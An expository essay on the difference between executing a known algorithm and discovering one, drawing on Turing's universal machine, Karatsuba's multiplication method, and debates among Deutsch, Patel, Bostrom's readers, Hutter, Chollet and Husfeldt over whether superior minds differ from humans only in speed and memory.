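# Executing a known algorithm versus discovering which algorithm to run

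## Following a procedure and finding one

An algorithm is a list of exact steps that leads from a question to its answer, such as the method for long multiplication that children learn at school. Someone can follow the steps without understanding why they work, and most people who can multiply could never have invented a way of multiplying. Philosophers, computer scientists and writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much the difference between following a procedure and finding one matters. Some hold that a person with pencil, paper and enough time could carry out any computation, so a superior mind could differ from a human one only in speed and memory. Others answer that finding the right procedure is a separate ability from following it, and that a mind might far surpass ours at finding procedures.

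Here, *execution* means carrying out a procedure that somebody has already supplied. *Discovery* means solving a problem by finding a procedure, an idea or a new way of describing the problem that nobody has supplied.

### What a universal machine can do

The belief that only time and memory limit execution rests on work by the English mathematician Alan Turing. Logicians in the 1930s wanted to know whether a mechanical method could decide if any given statement of formal logic was provable. To answer this, they first needed an exact definition of a mechanical method. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modeled his definition on a person calculating on paper.

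His imaginary machine works on a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of conditions. The condition and the scanned symbol together determine what the machine does next. It may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change to another condition. A table lists these rules. In modern terms, the table is a program, a finite list of exact instructions that a machine or a person can follow.

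Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end, and it needs four conditions. In the first the machine prints 0 and moves right. In the second it moves right again and leaves a blank. In the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right once more and returns to the first condition. (Turing kept alternate squares free for rough notes, which this machine happens not to need.)

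So far every job requires its own machine. Turing then showed how to write any table as a string of letters, and the letters as digits, so that the machine for 0, 1, 0, 1 turned into a whole number 47 digits long. That let him describe one more machine, the universal machine. Its own table contains the rules for reading another machine's description from the tape and doing, step by step, what that other machine would do. If U stands for the universal machine, p for a program and x for the data, then in present-day notation

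U(p, x) = p(x) for every program p and all data x.

Computer scientists call any system with this power, apart from limits of time and memory, Turing-complete.

A person has it too. Someone patient can write out the zeros and ones by following the four rules above on a strip of squared paper. With a different table, the same person will write a different sequence, though nothing about the person has changed. The American logician Alonzo Church, who had independently reached an equivalent definition, remarked in a review of Turing's paper that a human calculator with pencil, paper and explicit instructions is a kind of Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* quotes the remark and adds that the mind in Turing's argument was at this stage "only a mind following a rule". The comparison was easy to make in 1936, when "computer" was a job title and thousands of people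 in business, government and research did calculations by rote.

Following a procedure by hand has severe practical limits. One mechanical test in elementary logic checks whether a formula is true in all circumstances by trying every combination of true and false for its variables. A formula with 30 variables has more than a billion combinations, and a person who checked one each second without sleeping would need 34 years. People also run out of paper and make mistakes in long calculations.

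Another limit would remain even with endless time and paper. Some tables describe machines that get stuck and print only a finite number of digits. A universal machine can run any table, but Turing proved that no mechanical method can determine, for every table, whether its machine will get stuck. Suppose such a method existed. One could then go through all the tables in numerical order, list those whose machines never get stuck, and build a new machine from them. Its first digit would be the opposite of the first listed machine's first digit, its second digit the opposite of the second machine's second digit, and so on. The new machine never gets stuck, so it must itself be on the list, say in place k. But then its k-th digit would have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible.

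Where the program comes from matters more for the dispute about minds. In the equation above, p is on the left, among the things someone has to put in, and nothing in the equation shows how to get from a problem to the program that solves it. The usual definition of a mechanical method deliberately leaves this out too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for such a method: it consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it gives the right result in a finite number of steps if nobody makes an error; a human being could carry it out with only paper and pencil; and carrying it out requires "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity". The person at the desk counts as a Turing machine because the work requires no insight, though whoever wrote the instructions may have needed a great deal of it.

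Turing's paper contains a hint of this. Besides automatic machines, he defined "choice machines", which sometimes reach a point where the table allows more than one move and have to wait for an outside operator to pick. He noted that they would suit work with axiomatic systems, where the rules determine which inferences are legal but someone still has to choose which to draw. He then put them aside because his problem concerned only procedures that leave nothing to choose.

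Machines may still be able to discover algorithms, since a procedure that searches for procedures is itself a program that a universal machine can run. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether this closes the gap between execution and discovery.

### Multiplying 12 by 34

Multiplication offers a case small enough to check by hand. Write 12 as 10a + b, with a = 1 and b = 2, and write 34 as 10c + d, with c = 3 and d = 4. Then

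12 × 34 = 100ac + 10(ad + bc) + bd.

The school method works out all four products of digits: ac = 3, ad = 4, bc = 6 and bd = 8. The middle bracket is 4 + 6 = 10, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. Multiplying by 10 or 100 only puts zeros on the end of a number, so it does not count as a product.

The Russian mathematician Anatoly Karatsuba found a way to get the same answer from three products. His method computes ac = 3 and bd = 8 as before. It then adds the digits of each number, 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 4 = 7, and multiplies the two sums, which gives 21. Since (a + b)(c + d) equals ac + ad + bc + bd, taking away the two products already in hand leaves exactly the bracket in the middle:

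21 − 3 − 8 = 10.

The answer is again 300 + 100 + 8 = 408, and the method never computes ad or bc separately. Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* notes that adding the 1 and 2 of 12 is hardly a natural step when multiplying by 34.

Saving a product isn't worthwhile for numbers this small, because it requires extra additions and subtractions. It becomes worthwhile for long numbers, because adding two n-digit numbers takes about n steps, whereas multiplying them by the school method takes about n², one for each pair of digits. The trick also works on blocks of digits. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, we can split the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, and treat each half as a digit. This requires three products of two-digit numbers instead of four, and each of those requires three products of single digits instead of four, for a total of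 9 instead of 16.

The sum 56 + 78 = 134 has three digits, which is slightly inconvenient. Gashkov and Sergeev (2020), in their survey *Multiplication*, give a version of the formula that avoids this by multiplying differences instead of sums. Here the difference term is (12 − 34) × (78 − 56) = −484. The outer products are 12 × 56 = 672 and 34 × 78 = 2,652, the middle term is 672 + 2,652 − 484 = 2,840, and the answer is 6,720,000 + 284,000 + 2,652 = 7,006,652.

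Doubling the length of the numbers thus triples the number of digit products in Karatsuba's method and quadruples it in the school method. For numbers with n = 2^m digits, Karatsuba's method uses 3^m products, which equals n^(log₂3), or about n^1.585. The additions it also requires do not change the exponent. According to Scientific American, multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a million digit products by the school method and fewer than 57,000 by Karatsuba's.

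A child who knows the times tables and can add and subtract can learn, in a short lesson, to multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n² steps. Yet Andrey Kolmogorov, a leading mathematician of the twentieth century, conjectured that no such method existed. According to the University of Seville's *Multiplication is easier than you might think*, he reasoned that the school method was some 4,000 years old, and someone would have found a better one by now if one existed.

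Kolmogorov presented the conjecture to a seminar at Moscow University in the autumn of 1960. Karatsuba, then a 23-year-old student, was there, and he later told the story in Karatsuba (1995), *The complexity of computations*. He began by trying to prove a lower bound, which would have supported Kolmogorov. In less than a week he saw that the algorithm he meant to use in the proof was faster than n². Kolmogorov was "very agitated", explained the method at the next meeting, and then ended the seminar. The result was published as Karatsuba and Ofman (1962), *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers*. According to Scientific American, Kolmogorov wrote the paper himself, and Karatsuba learned of it when the reprints arrived.

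The 4,000 years make the discovery look harder than it was. For most of that time hardly anyone was looking for a faster method, because people rarely had to multiply numbers of many digits. The University of Seville page notes that even Gauss did not think of improving on the school method. The programming language Python uses Karatsuba's method only for numbers of about 630 digits or more, because for smaller numbers the extra bookkeeping takes more time than the method saves. Once Kolmogorov had stated the question precisely, one student answered it in a few days. Still, speed and memory do not explain why Karatsuba was the one who found the method, since a scribe 4,000 years ago who could add, subtract and multiply digits could have executed it if given the instructions.

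More methods followed quickly once people knew that n² was not the minimum. Andrei Toom, another Moscow student, published a faster one in 1963. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven described a method that takes about n log n steps, which many theorists suspect is the best possible. It is faster than the other methods only for numbers too large to be of any use, but a person with enough paper could in principle follow it too.

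### Three forms of superintelligence

The distinction also appears in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about what might happen if machines became better thinkers than people. Its third chapter describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, as in a company or a scientific field, and does best on tasks that split into parts. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes the third form, quality superintelligence, as at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom compares this to the difference in quality of thinking between people and other animals, and to the similar difference between people who have a particular cognitive capability and people who lack it.

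In the autumn of 2014 LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, hosted a weekly reading group on the book *Superintelligence*. According to the *Superintelligence reading group* announcement, the group ran on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the safety of advanced AI. The group reached the third chapter in October, with a post called *Superintelligence 5*. The post compares the ways an intelligence can improve with the ways a baker can, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. It also says that quality is harder to make sense of than speed or quantity. Someone who works at ten times normal speed should find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but it is not obvious what ten times the quality of thought would be.

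Bostrom acknowledged that the forms of superintelligence converge in the long run. They have different "direct reach", meaning that each suits different tasks, but the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. One questioner in the group's discussion asked whether quality was a separate form at all. The group credited note 14 of the chapter with the point that human beings can carry out the steps of a Turing machine, very slowly, and that a Turing machine can probably compute everything that is computable. Human beings can therefore solve every computable problem. A quality superintelligence would then seem to be just radically faster than a human at those problems, and the questioner asked how it differed from a speed superintelligence.

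The argument depends on the superior mind's thinking being computation, which most people in this debate would grant. If it is, universality implies that some program reproduces each of its feats, and that a person with enough time and paper could work through that program. It does not follow that the person could have solved the problem unaided, because they start with the right program. Several members of the group objected at once that somebody has to work out what to run. For example, in the autumn of 1960 Kolmogorov could have executed Karatsuba's method as well as anyone, but he did not know it existed.

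Turing recognized this difference in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He wrote that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who keeps strictly to his instructions is in effect a universal machine. But he thought an infant's untrained mind needs both "discipline" and "initiative" to become intelligent, and that discipline alone is not enough. By discipline he meant the capacity to do as instructed, which in its most extreme form means converting a brain or a machine into a universal machine.

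Turing defined initiative only as whatever intelligence requires beyond discipline. He asked researchers to find out what this is in human beings and to try to copy it in machines. He proposed that much of it is search, and he gave a rough estimate of how much work a search through programs would take.

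## The view that only speed and memory separate minds

Turing left it to researchers to find out what initiative is. People who hold that minds differ only in speed and memory expect the answer to be a computation of some kind, and therefore something a human brain can do too. The best-known defender of this view is David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing. In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

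1. A human brain is Turing-complete, so it can run any program, given enough time and memory.
2. Whatever limits a brain's hardware imposes are limits of speed or memory.
3. People can extend both with tools, from pencil and paper to computers, until they match any other mind.
4. Discovery is itself a computation that a brain carries out.

The conclusion is that no mind has an ability that human minds lack in principle.

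Only the fourth premise is about discovery. The other three are about execution, and someone could accept all of them and still believe that no list of instructions produces insight. If discovery is a computation, universality seems to apply to it too.

### Limits of hardware

In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch, who uses AGI to mean a program with every mental ability that people have, divided the argument into hardware and software.

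Deutsch said that the brain, as hardware, can run any program, within practical limits. People die, so they can have only so many conversations, and some tasks require more computing than anyone could finish. The traveling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and many versions of it would take a brain longer than the age of the universe. Deutsch counts these limits as shortages of time and memory, separate from the question of what a brain can compute.

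Deutsch thinks technology can make up for the brain's limits in both speed and memory. If a computer can think faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he notes that people have had technical help with thinking since the invention of writing and tallying. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, subject only to limits of speed and memory that technology can equalize. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily, but he did not pursue the point.

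The traveling salesman problem also shows that whether a computer is fast enough to solve a problem depends partly on which methods one knows. Thirty cities allow about 4.4 × 10^30 different round trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 10,000 times the present age of the universe. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that finds the best routes through small groups of cities and builds up to larger groups. For 30 cities it takes about a trillion steps, which the same computer could finish in roughly a quarter of an hour, though it would have to store billions of intermediate results.

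Some brains might also contain special equipment that others lack. Deutsch attributed a view of this kind to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who thinks extraterrestrials might understand something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answered with a thought experiment in which one part of the brain produces mathematical insight and somebody is born without it. That part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could give the person the missing ability.

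This works if brains are physical objects that a computer can simulate, which few people in the dispute deny. But the patient is missing a program as well as a piece of tissue, so whoever builds the device has to know what the missing part computes and supply that program.

### The program that people already run

Universality doesn't make a machine creative, and Deutsch has never claimed it does. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Joseph Walker's conversation with him and Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, Deutsch remarked that the computer in his washing machine is universal. One can program such a machine to do any computation, but it comes with almost none of the knowledge this requires. Once computers are large enough, he said, the real problem is "creating the knowledge to write the program".

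Deutsch sees creativity as a kind of program that makes new explanations by guessing and then criticizing the guesses. Nobody had worked out how to write it when he discussed it in a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form. He argued that universality proves AGI is possible, and complained that nobody was any better at programming one than Turing would have been. He reasoned that because people are creative and apes are not, the information for creativity must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He thought it plausible that a single idea was missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

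Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, despite its smaller memory, if someone could make the intricate changes to its neurons that this would take. On this account, an ape lacks the software rather than the hardware. Patel brought up a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping on the handle, without having seen another cat do it. Deutsch credited this to a sophisticated inborn program for moving through unfamiliar places. He said a dog stuck in a bush just shakes itself because it has no program for making matters temporarily worse to get out.

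Deutsch thinks that every person runs the creative program, and that people in prehistory did too. They needed it even to imitate one another, since nobody can copy a complex skill like making fire without guessing what each step is for. Yet they invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years because, he argues, their cultures suppressed new ideas. His account therefore implies that having the program is not enough to make people discover much.

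Deutsch also objected when Pinker called intelligence an algorithm. Strictly speaking, an algorithm has to finish and produce the result it was designed to compute. Someone who spends a year on an unsolved problem in physics may find a solution, find nothing, or conclude that the problem is insoluble. Deutsch therefore prefers to call himself a computer program. This matters for the fourth premise because discovery can be a computation without being a procedure that guarantees an answer.

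In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch responds to the objection that another mind could run a better creative program than ours. If its advantage is speed and memory, he argues, computers can supply these. If no tool could ever give us the advantage, then part of the world is inexplicable to us, which he regards as an appeal to the supernatural. His argument depends on his wider thesis that people can understand whatever can be explained. It also concerns understanding an explanation, which is easier than thinking of it first.

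Deutsch was more tentative about whether the ability to explain comes all at once. In the book, he guesses that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, but he allows that there might be intermediate levels of universality. The LessWrong commenter alanf, who defends him, points out that Deutsch would hardly need such levels if being Turing-complete were the same as being able to explain things.

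An example he gave Pinker suggests why he expects a creative program to be unrestricted. In 1900 nobody would have guessed that the uranium atom could be used to produce plenty of electricity. A machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power, and any other limit on its ideas would eventually have kept it from some solution. This is a good reason to think that a limited discoverer eventually gets stuck, but it doesn't show that two unlimited ones would think of using uranium equally soon.

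### Patel's objection

Patel asked whether everyone can explain what the cleverest people can. By his account, 21 to 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level in the National Adult Literacy Survey, and could not find the expiry date on a driver's license or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have created the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm, an early demonstration of the power of quantum computers. If not, he thought, the theory that people are "universal explainers" fails.

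Deutsch granted that some people have brain damage, but said that a problem affecting 24 percent of the population must be a software problem. Wanting to learn is only part of it, since a person's existing ideas may not have prepared them for the new ones. He gave the example of Brett Hall, a follower of his ideas, who would like to speak Mandarin but not enough to do the work of learning it. A couple of generations ago, Deutsch's relatives had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. He thinks people who can't read a driver's license are in a similar position, except that they would have to learn a whole intellectual culture as well as the language.

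Patel doubted that these were really choices, because the same people do worse on tests and take less demanding jobs for lower pay, as one would expect if they were simply less able. He also said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of 0.8. Deutsch suggested that the cause might be something nobody has measured, such as how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. Patel replied that adoptive parents would then have to respond reliably to a trait researchers have failed to identify. Deutsch answered that parents unconsciously take in a great deal about their children. That is possible, but he offered no evidence for it, and Patel's explanation is simpler.

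Patel's question also changed during the conversation, from whether anyone could *create* the theory of quantum computing to whether people who cannot read well could *learn* about it if the culture were different. Deutsch said yes to the second question. Mandarin is a poor test of the first, because hundreds of millions of people already speak it and can teach it. Even if every healthy adult could learn quantum computing, very few people were in a position to invent it, and only some of them did.

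Patel criticized the theory again in an essay, *Contra David Deutsch on AI* (17 January 2022), arguing that it cannot explain why some animals are smart and some people are stupid. Podcast hosts discussed the essay in two episodes. In the first, *Universality and IQ*, they compared it with Hall's position that everyone has an equal capacity to learn and that people differ only in what interests them, and asked whether universality implies that position. In the second, *Computational and Explanatory Universality*, they criticized Patel's rival theory, the "Hardware+Scaling hypothesis", but credited him for admitting that it has problems.

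Hall's claim doesn't follow from universality. Two people might both be able to learn anything, while one took ten times as long. Deutsch himself says in his 2012 essay that an exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. He attributes differences between people mostly to software, so giving everyone faster hardware would presumably leave that gap in place. An artificial mind might have a similar advantage over the most creative people, and the argument from hardware doesn't rule this out.

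### Faster machines and universal learners

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) wrote in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* that if machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can do if given ten times as long. This sounds like support for the view.

Davis used the point for a different purpose in his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He took Bostrom to be claiming that a machine with human intelligence would become a superintelligence if it were just made faster and bigger. Davis replied that running faster only saves time. He added that nobody knows how processing speed, brain size or memory relate to intelligence in a qualitative sense, and that they don't seem to explain much of the difference in intelligence between people. This counts against the view that only speed and memory matter. The remark about A and B is also true only if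 both machines run the same program. A slow computer using Held and Karp's method would easily beat a fast one that checked every route.

In online debates about superintelligence, some other defenders of the view argue from the difference between people and chimpanzees. They say the human brain is a universal learner, meaning roughly that it can eventually learn any real-world subject that another mind can, and they think there is no higher threshold to cross. Chimpanzees will never build a rocket, however long they have. The defenders see no comparable feat that a superintelligence could manage but human civilization could not, given the lifetime of the universe.

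Defenders of this view accept that differences in speed and memory can matter. A machine that had a larger working memory and could follow many lines of thought at once might solve, in a reasonable time, problems that would take human mathematicians centuries. One defender concedes that it might even use abstractions too large for a human brain to hold, and that this could be a difference in quality.

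Critics have asked where the threshold for universal learning is. Many people would probably not invent quantum physics even if they never aged and had a laptop. Either those people are not universal learners, or the threshold is blurred and there may be minds more capable than the cleverest human's. Another critic asked what would have stopped a chimpanzee from making the same argument when comparing itself with an ant. Defenders can answer that people have open-ended language and explanation, which chimpanzees lack. But nobody in these debates has defined universal learning precisely enough to prove that no higher ability exists.

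It also matters that the comparison is with human *civilization*. A civilization can build rockets because a few of its members worked out how and many others learned from them. We can learn from its record what people can achieve when they share their discoveries, but little about what any one of them would have discovered.

### From computable to found

The gap in the argument is easiest to see in the notation of the universal machine. Suppose a superior mind finds methods by running a program s. Given a problem x, s produces a program p that solves it. A person can run s too, so

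U(s, x) = s(x) = p.

The four premises show that some program s would lead a human brain to p, but somebody still has to supply s. A person actually runs a different program, h. Whether that person would find p depends on h(x), and the premises don't show that h would lead to p.

The same premises apply to the computer in Deutsch's washing machine. It is universal, engineers can add to its speed and memory, and discovery is a computation whether a chip or a brain does it. The premises would therefore show that no mind has an ability the washing machine lacks in principle. In a sense that's true, because the computer could make discoveries with the right program and enough memory, but nobody would infer that it is as good at finding multiplication methods as Karatsuba was.

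alanf has a reply on behalf of the view. If people learn how to write AGIs, they will be able to simulate them, and if people never learn how, there won't be any. So whenever a superior artificial mind exists, its makers will have s. This may be so, but they might never have made the mind's discoveries without it. Nor does the reply cover a mind that somebody else built, or one that evolved elsewhere.

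A person could also search for p blindly, by listing all possible programs in order of length, running them all a little at a time, and testing each result with a checker, a procedure that determines whether a proposed solution is correct. If some program solves the problem, the search will eventually reach it. For problems with a checker, people could therefore in principle find whatever a superior mind could find, though the search may take far longer than the universe will last. Because the search requires no insight, the washing machine's processor could in principle do it too.

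Deutsch cannot rely on blind search. He agrees that the quest for understanding is a search in the broadest sense, but he says that the space of ideas is far too large to search exhaustively and that no criterion of truth exists for checking an explanation. He relies instead on his belief that everyone already runs the creative program. This in effect adds a fifth premise, that h can reach whatever s can, apart from differences in speed and memory. The premise is a conjecture about how the creative program works, made when nobody could write that program, and Turing's results do not support it.

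Even if the conjecture is true, two programs that can reach the same ideas may try them in different orders. Suppose a list has a million ideas, only one of which is right, and two people can each test one idea a second. One finds the right idea after ten seconds, and the other after ten days. Both would find it eventually, and they already have the same speed and memory, so equalizing their hardware would not close the gap.

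Deutsch's account of chess programs fits this. He credits every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 to ingenious ways of limiting the search to promising moves. He denies that a creative mind could work by narrowing its search toward a fixed goal, but a mind without a fixed goal still has to try some ideas before others. He could answer that a better order is itself an idea, which the slower searcher could learn from the faster one. He may well be right, but the faster searcher would still have had to find that order first.

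## The view that a superior mind finds better procedures

People who hold this view usually accept that a human could run any program, but they think some minds may be far better than others at working out which program to run.

### A monkey with an unlimited computer

In the reading group's discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter imagined receiving a universal machine from a Dark Lord and giving it to a monkey. The machine was faster than any computer that known physics seems to allow. The monkey would have a fairly good idea of what it wanted, such as unlimited bananas, but no idea how to use the machine to get them.

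The commenter expected to do better, and could think of some interesting and fairly safe uses for such a powerful computer. But owning it would not make it easy to make all the changes the commenter wanted in the world, or even to find a really good strategy for making them. The owner would still have to decide which algorithms suit which real-world problems, and would be no better at that than before.

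Speed and memory can't explain the difference between the two owners, since both have the same machine. Someone who thinks that people are universal learners could answer that the monkey is below the threshold for universal learning. But that doesn't explain why the human owner, who is above the threshold, still can't get most of what they want from a practically unlimited computer.

A human owner could still accomplish a lot by using blind search on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as finding a proof of a provable theorem. But nobody knows how to write a program that checks a plan to end poverty, because it would have to predict how the whole world would respond.

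Another member of the group said, in effect, that an agent who could do any intellectual task by carrying out the right procedure may still be unable to figure out which procedure to perform. One reply described figuring out the procedure as a design task, in which someone has to define the goal, lay out the alternatives, search them using shortcuts, and test the result. The commenter added that people repeatedly fail at design, though they have succeeded often enough to build civilizations.

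The group also disagreed about how well people can execute algorithms. One member had emulated a Turing machine in a class and thought that even a massive team would struggle to do it. Another replied that people can organize a calculation so that it tolerates mistakes. Suppose a person gets each step wrong 5 percent of the time, at random. If they do every step three times and take the majority result, the error rate per step falls below 0.75 percent, and with five repetitions it falls to about 0.12 percent. Extra time can therefore make up for careless execution, but repeating the steps doesn't correct a wrong procedure.

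The essayist Gwern makes a similar point with an ant in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. An ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might in some sense understand human civilization. But the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant, and someone would have had to set the ant up to use them well.

### Speed without intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked what would increase if computers kept getting faster without limit. He assumed that a Turing machine could compute everything in nature, including human minds, as do those who think that only speed and memory matter.

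He imagined a simulated world with intelligent inhabitants. If its operators doubled the speed of the whole simulation, the inhabitants would think twice as fast, but everything around them would also happen twice as fast, so they would notice no change. If they had a window onto our world, we would look slower to them "but not dumber".

The result changes if only the inhabitants speed up. They then have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. If their surroundings speed up instead, they get more information for each decision but less time to think about it. Hutter suspects that both kinds of speedup help only up to a limit.

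Hutter then asked whether, if two programs always give the same output for the same input, the faster one is more intelligent. He left the question open, but anyone who answers no has accepted that speed and intelligence are different things. Karatsuba's method and the school method are such a pair, since they give the same answer to every multiplication. It would be odd to call Karatsuba's method cleverer at multiplying, though it took a clever person to find it.

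A deadline makes the answer less clear. If both programs have to stop after a minute, the faster one will solve problems that the slower one can't. Many AI programs also give better answers the longer they run. A chess program, for example, usually plays better if it has time to look more moves ahead. Extra speed leads such programs to more intelligent decisions, and Hutter concedes that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence". He adds that on realistic learning problems these programs tend to level off before they reach the best possible answer. More speed won't help after that point, but a better program might.

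Hutter also considered whether intelligence has an upper limit. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe games, players could learn a perfect strategy and after that could differ only in speed. His preferred measure of intelligence, how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments, also has a maximum, but only an ideal agent that no computer could run would reach it. If people were already close to that maximum, the view that only speed and memory separate minds would be roughly right.

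Hutter doubts that we are so close, but he can't rule it out. He points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not faster, and that dogs are more than faster worms, even if nobody can say exactly what the difference is. He sees no good reason to think that the series ends with us. This is an extrapolation, and Deutsch would reject it because he thinks that people have a creative program that dogs lack and that no further step of this kind exists. The comparison with dogs shows that minds can differ in something other than speed, but not that any mind could differ from ours in the same way.

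### Skill as a product

The AI researcher François Chollet gives an influential definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. He calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence".

He separates the two because developers can give a machine as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because the intelligence behind its moves may have been that of the researchers who wrote it.

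Chollet's formal version has two phases. During training, the system faces a series of situations from a task. For each one it writes what he calls a skill program, which runs on a universal machine and produces a response. The task returns a score and feedback, which the system uses to write its next skill program. In the second phase, the last skill program runs on new situations without the system's involvement. The score in this phase measures the program's skill, while intelligence is a property of the system that wrote the program. The first phase is thus discovery and the second execution, although Chollet notes that in real life a learner keeps adapting during the test.

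To measure what a system knew at the start, he uses description length, the number of bits needed to write a program down in a chosen language. Let p be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and H(p) its description length. Let H(p | s) be the number of bits that someone who already had a copy of the untrained system s would still need in order to write p. The system's prior knowledge is then

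P = (H(p) − H(p | s)) / H(p).

If p is 1,000 bits long and someone who has s needs only 300 more bits to produce it, the prior knowledge is 0.7. If somebody has built the whole solution into the system, the prior knowledge is 1, and we can't infer anything about the system's ability to learn from its success.

Chollet similarly measures a task's difficulty by how much the program a system eventually needs differs from the shortest one that fits its training. Suppose a learner sees two labeled points on a line, with −0.75 marked false and 0.15 marked true. A very short rule that labels every number above zero as true fits both. The next point, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one.

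None of these quantities includes running time, and Chollet discusses efficiency in time and computation separately. Other things being equal, a system that needed ten examples and a century would count as more intelligent than one that needed a thousand examples and a second. This separates intelligence from speed completely, which may be more than most people want. The definition also cannot be applied exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. Chollet used it mainly to help design the ARC benchmark, a set of puzzles.

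Others have questioned how much the definition covers. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that acquiring skills efficiently is all people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, warns that a test based on one kind of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

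Chollet also reports evidence about the limits of human problem-solving. People are very good at small traveling salesman problems when the cities are points on a flat map. They find nearly the shortest route by eye, and the time they take grows roughly in proportion to the number of cities. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did much worse, falling short of even the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining city. Anyone with a ruler could follow that rule, so people probably did badly because they failed to find a good procedure, not because they lacked speed or memory.

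Chollet attributes this to evolution, which adapted our brains to find short paths across the ground. He concludes that human intelligence is specialized, and that we have no prior reason to treat its efficiency as an upper limit.

### The Library of Turing

Skeptics about superintelligence can use the same distinction between running a program and finding one. If finding the right program is the hard part, building a superior mind will also be hard, because someone must first find the program for it. The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt makes this argument in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in Turing's Library", 2015), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

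Husfeldt adapts a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a library that holds every possible book of a certain length, nearly all of them gibberish. In his version the books contain computer code, and every room has a computer to run it on. One book holds a single line that prints "Hello, world!". Another holds Eliza, a program from 1966 that keeps up a conversation by rearranging what the user types. If minds are computations, which Husfeldt accepts, some book describes Einstein's brain. Another must describe something far superior to any human brain, since it would be smug to assume that evolution on Earth had already produced the best possible problem solver. He calls this program the monster.

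Husfeldt argues that a computer could not in practice find the monster by trying every book, because the number of books grows too quickly with their length. A modern computer that had started at the Big Bang would only be about halfway through the "Hello, world!" line by now. One can therefore believe that a superintelligent program exists without worrying that anyone will find it.

Husfeldt knew that blind search is not the only way through the library to intelligence, since evolution reached the human brain by a long series of small improvements. But he thought nobody knew how to recognize such a path of small improvements or follow it efficiently, and he considered machine learning an unlikely route. He also pointed out that for many computational problems, nobody has found anything better than exhaustive search. He admitted that he might be wrong, since he was betting the future of civilization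 on the difficulty of a problem he could not define.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, replied that the argument would succeed only if the library had no structure, meaning that one book gave no clue to where better ones were. Programmers could not write useful software in such a library. Häggström compares the argument with one by William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, who tried to prove evolution impossible by assuming, without saying so, that the space of possible DNA sequences has no structure. He stresses that Husfeldt, unlike Dembski, openly admits that there may be better methods than blind search. Häggström and Husfeldt therefore disagree about how much the structure helps. Häggström thinks that people can imitate evolution and also use their intelligence to make larger jumps than evolution could.

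The "Hello, world!" line shows how much structure can help. It has 23 characters, and Husfeldt allows 128 possible symbols for each. If someone said after every guess which characters were right, one could try a whole line of the first symbol, then a whole line of the second, and so on, and 128 guesses would be enough. Real problems rarely offer such good hints, because whoever gave them would have to know the answer already. But weaker hints are common. For example, a program that passes seven out of ten tests is often a better starting point than one that passes none.

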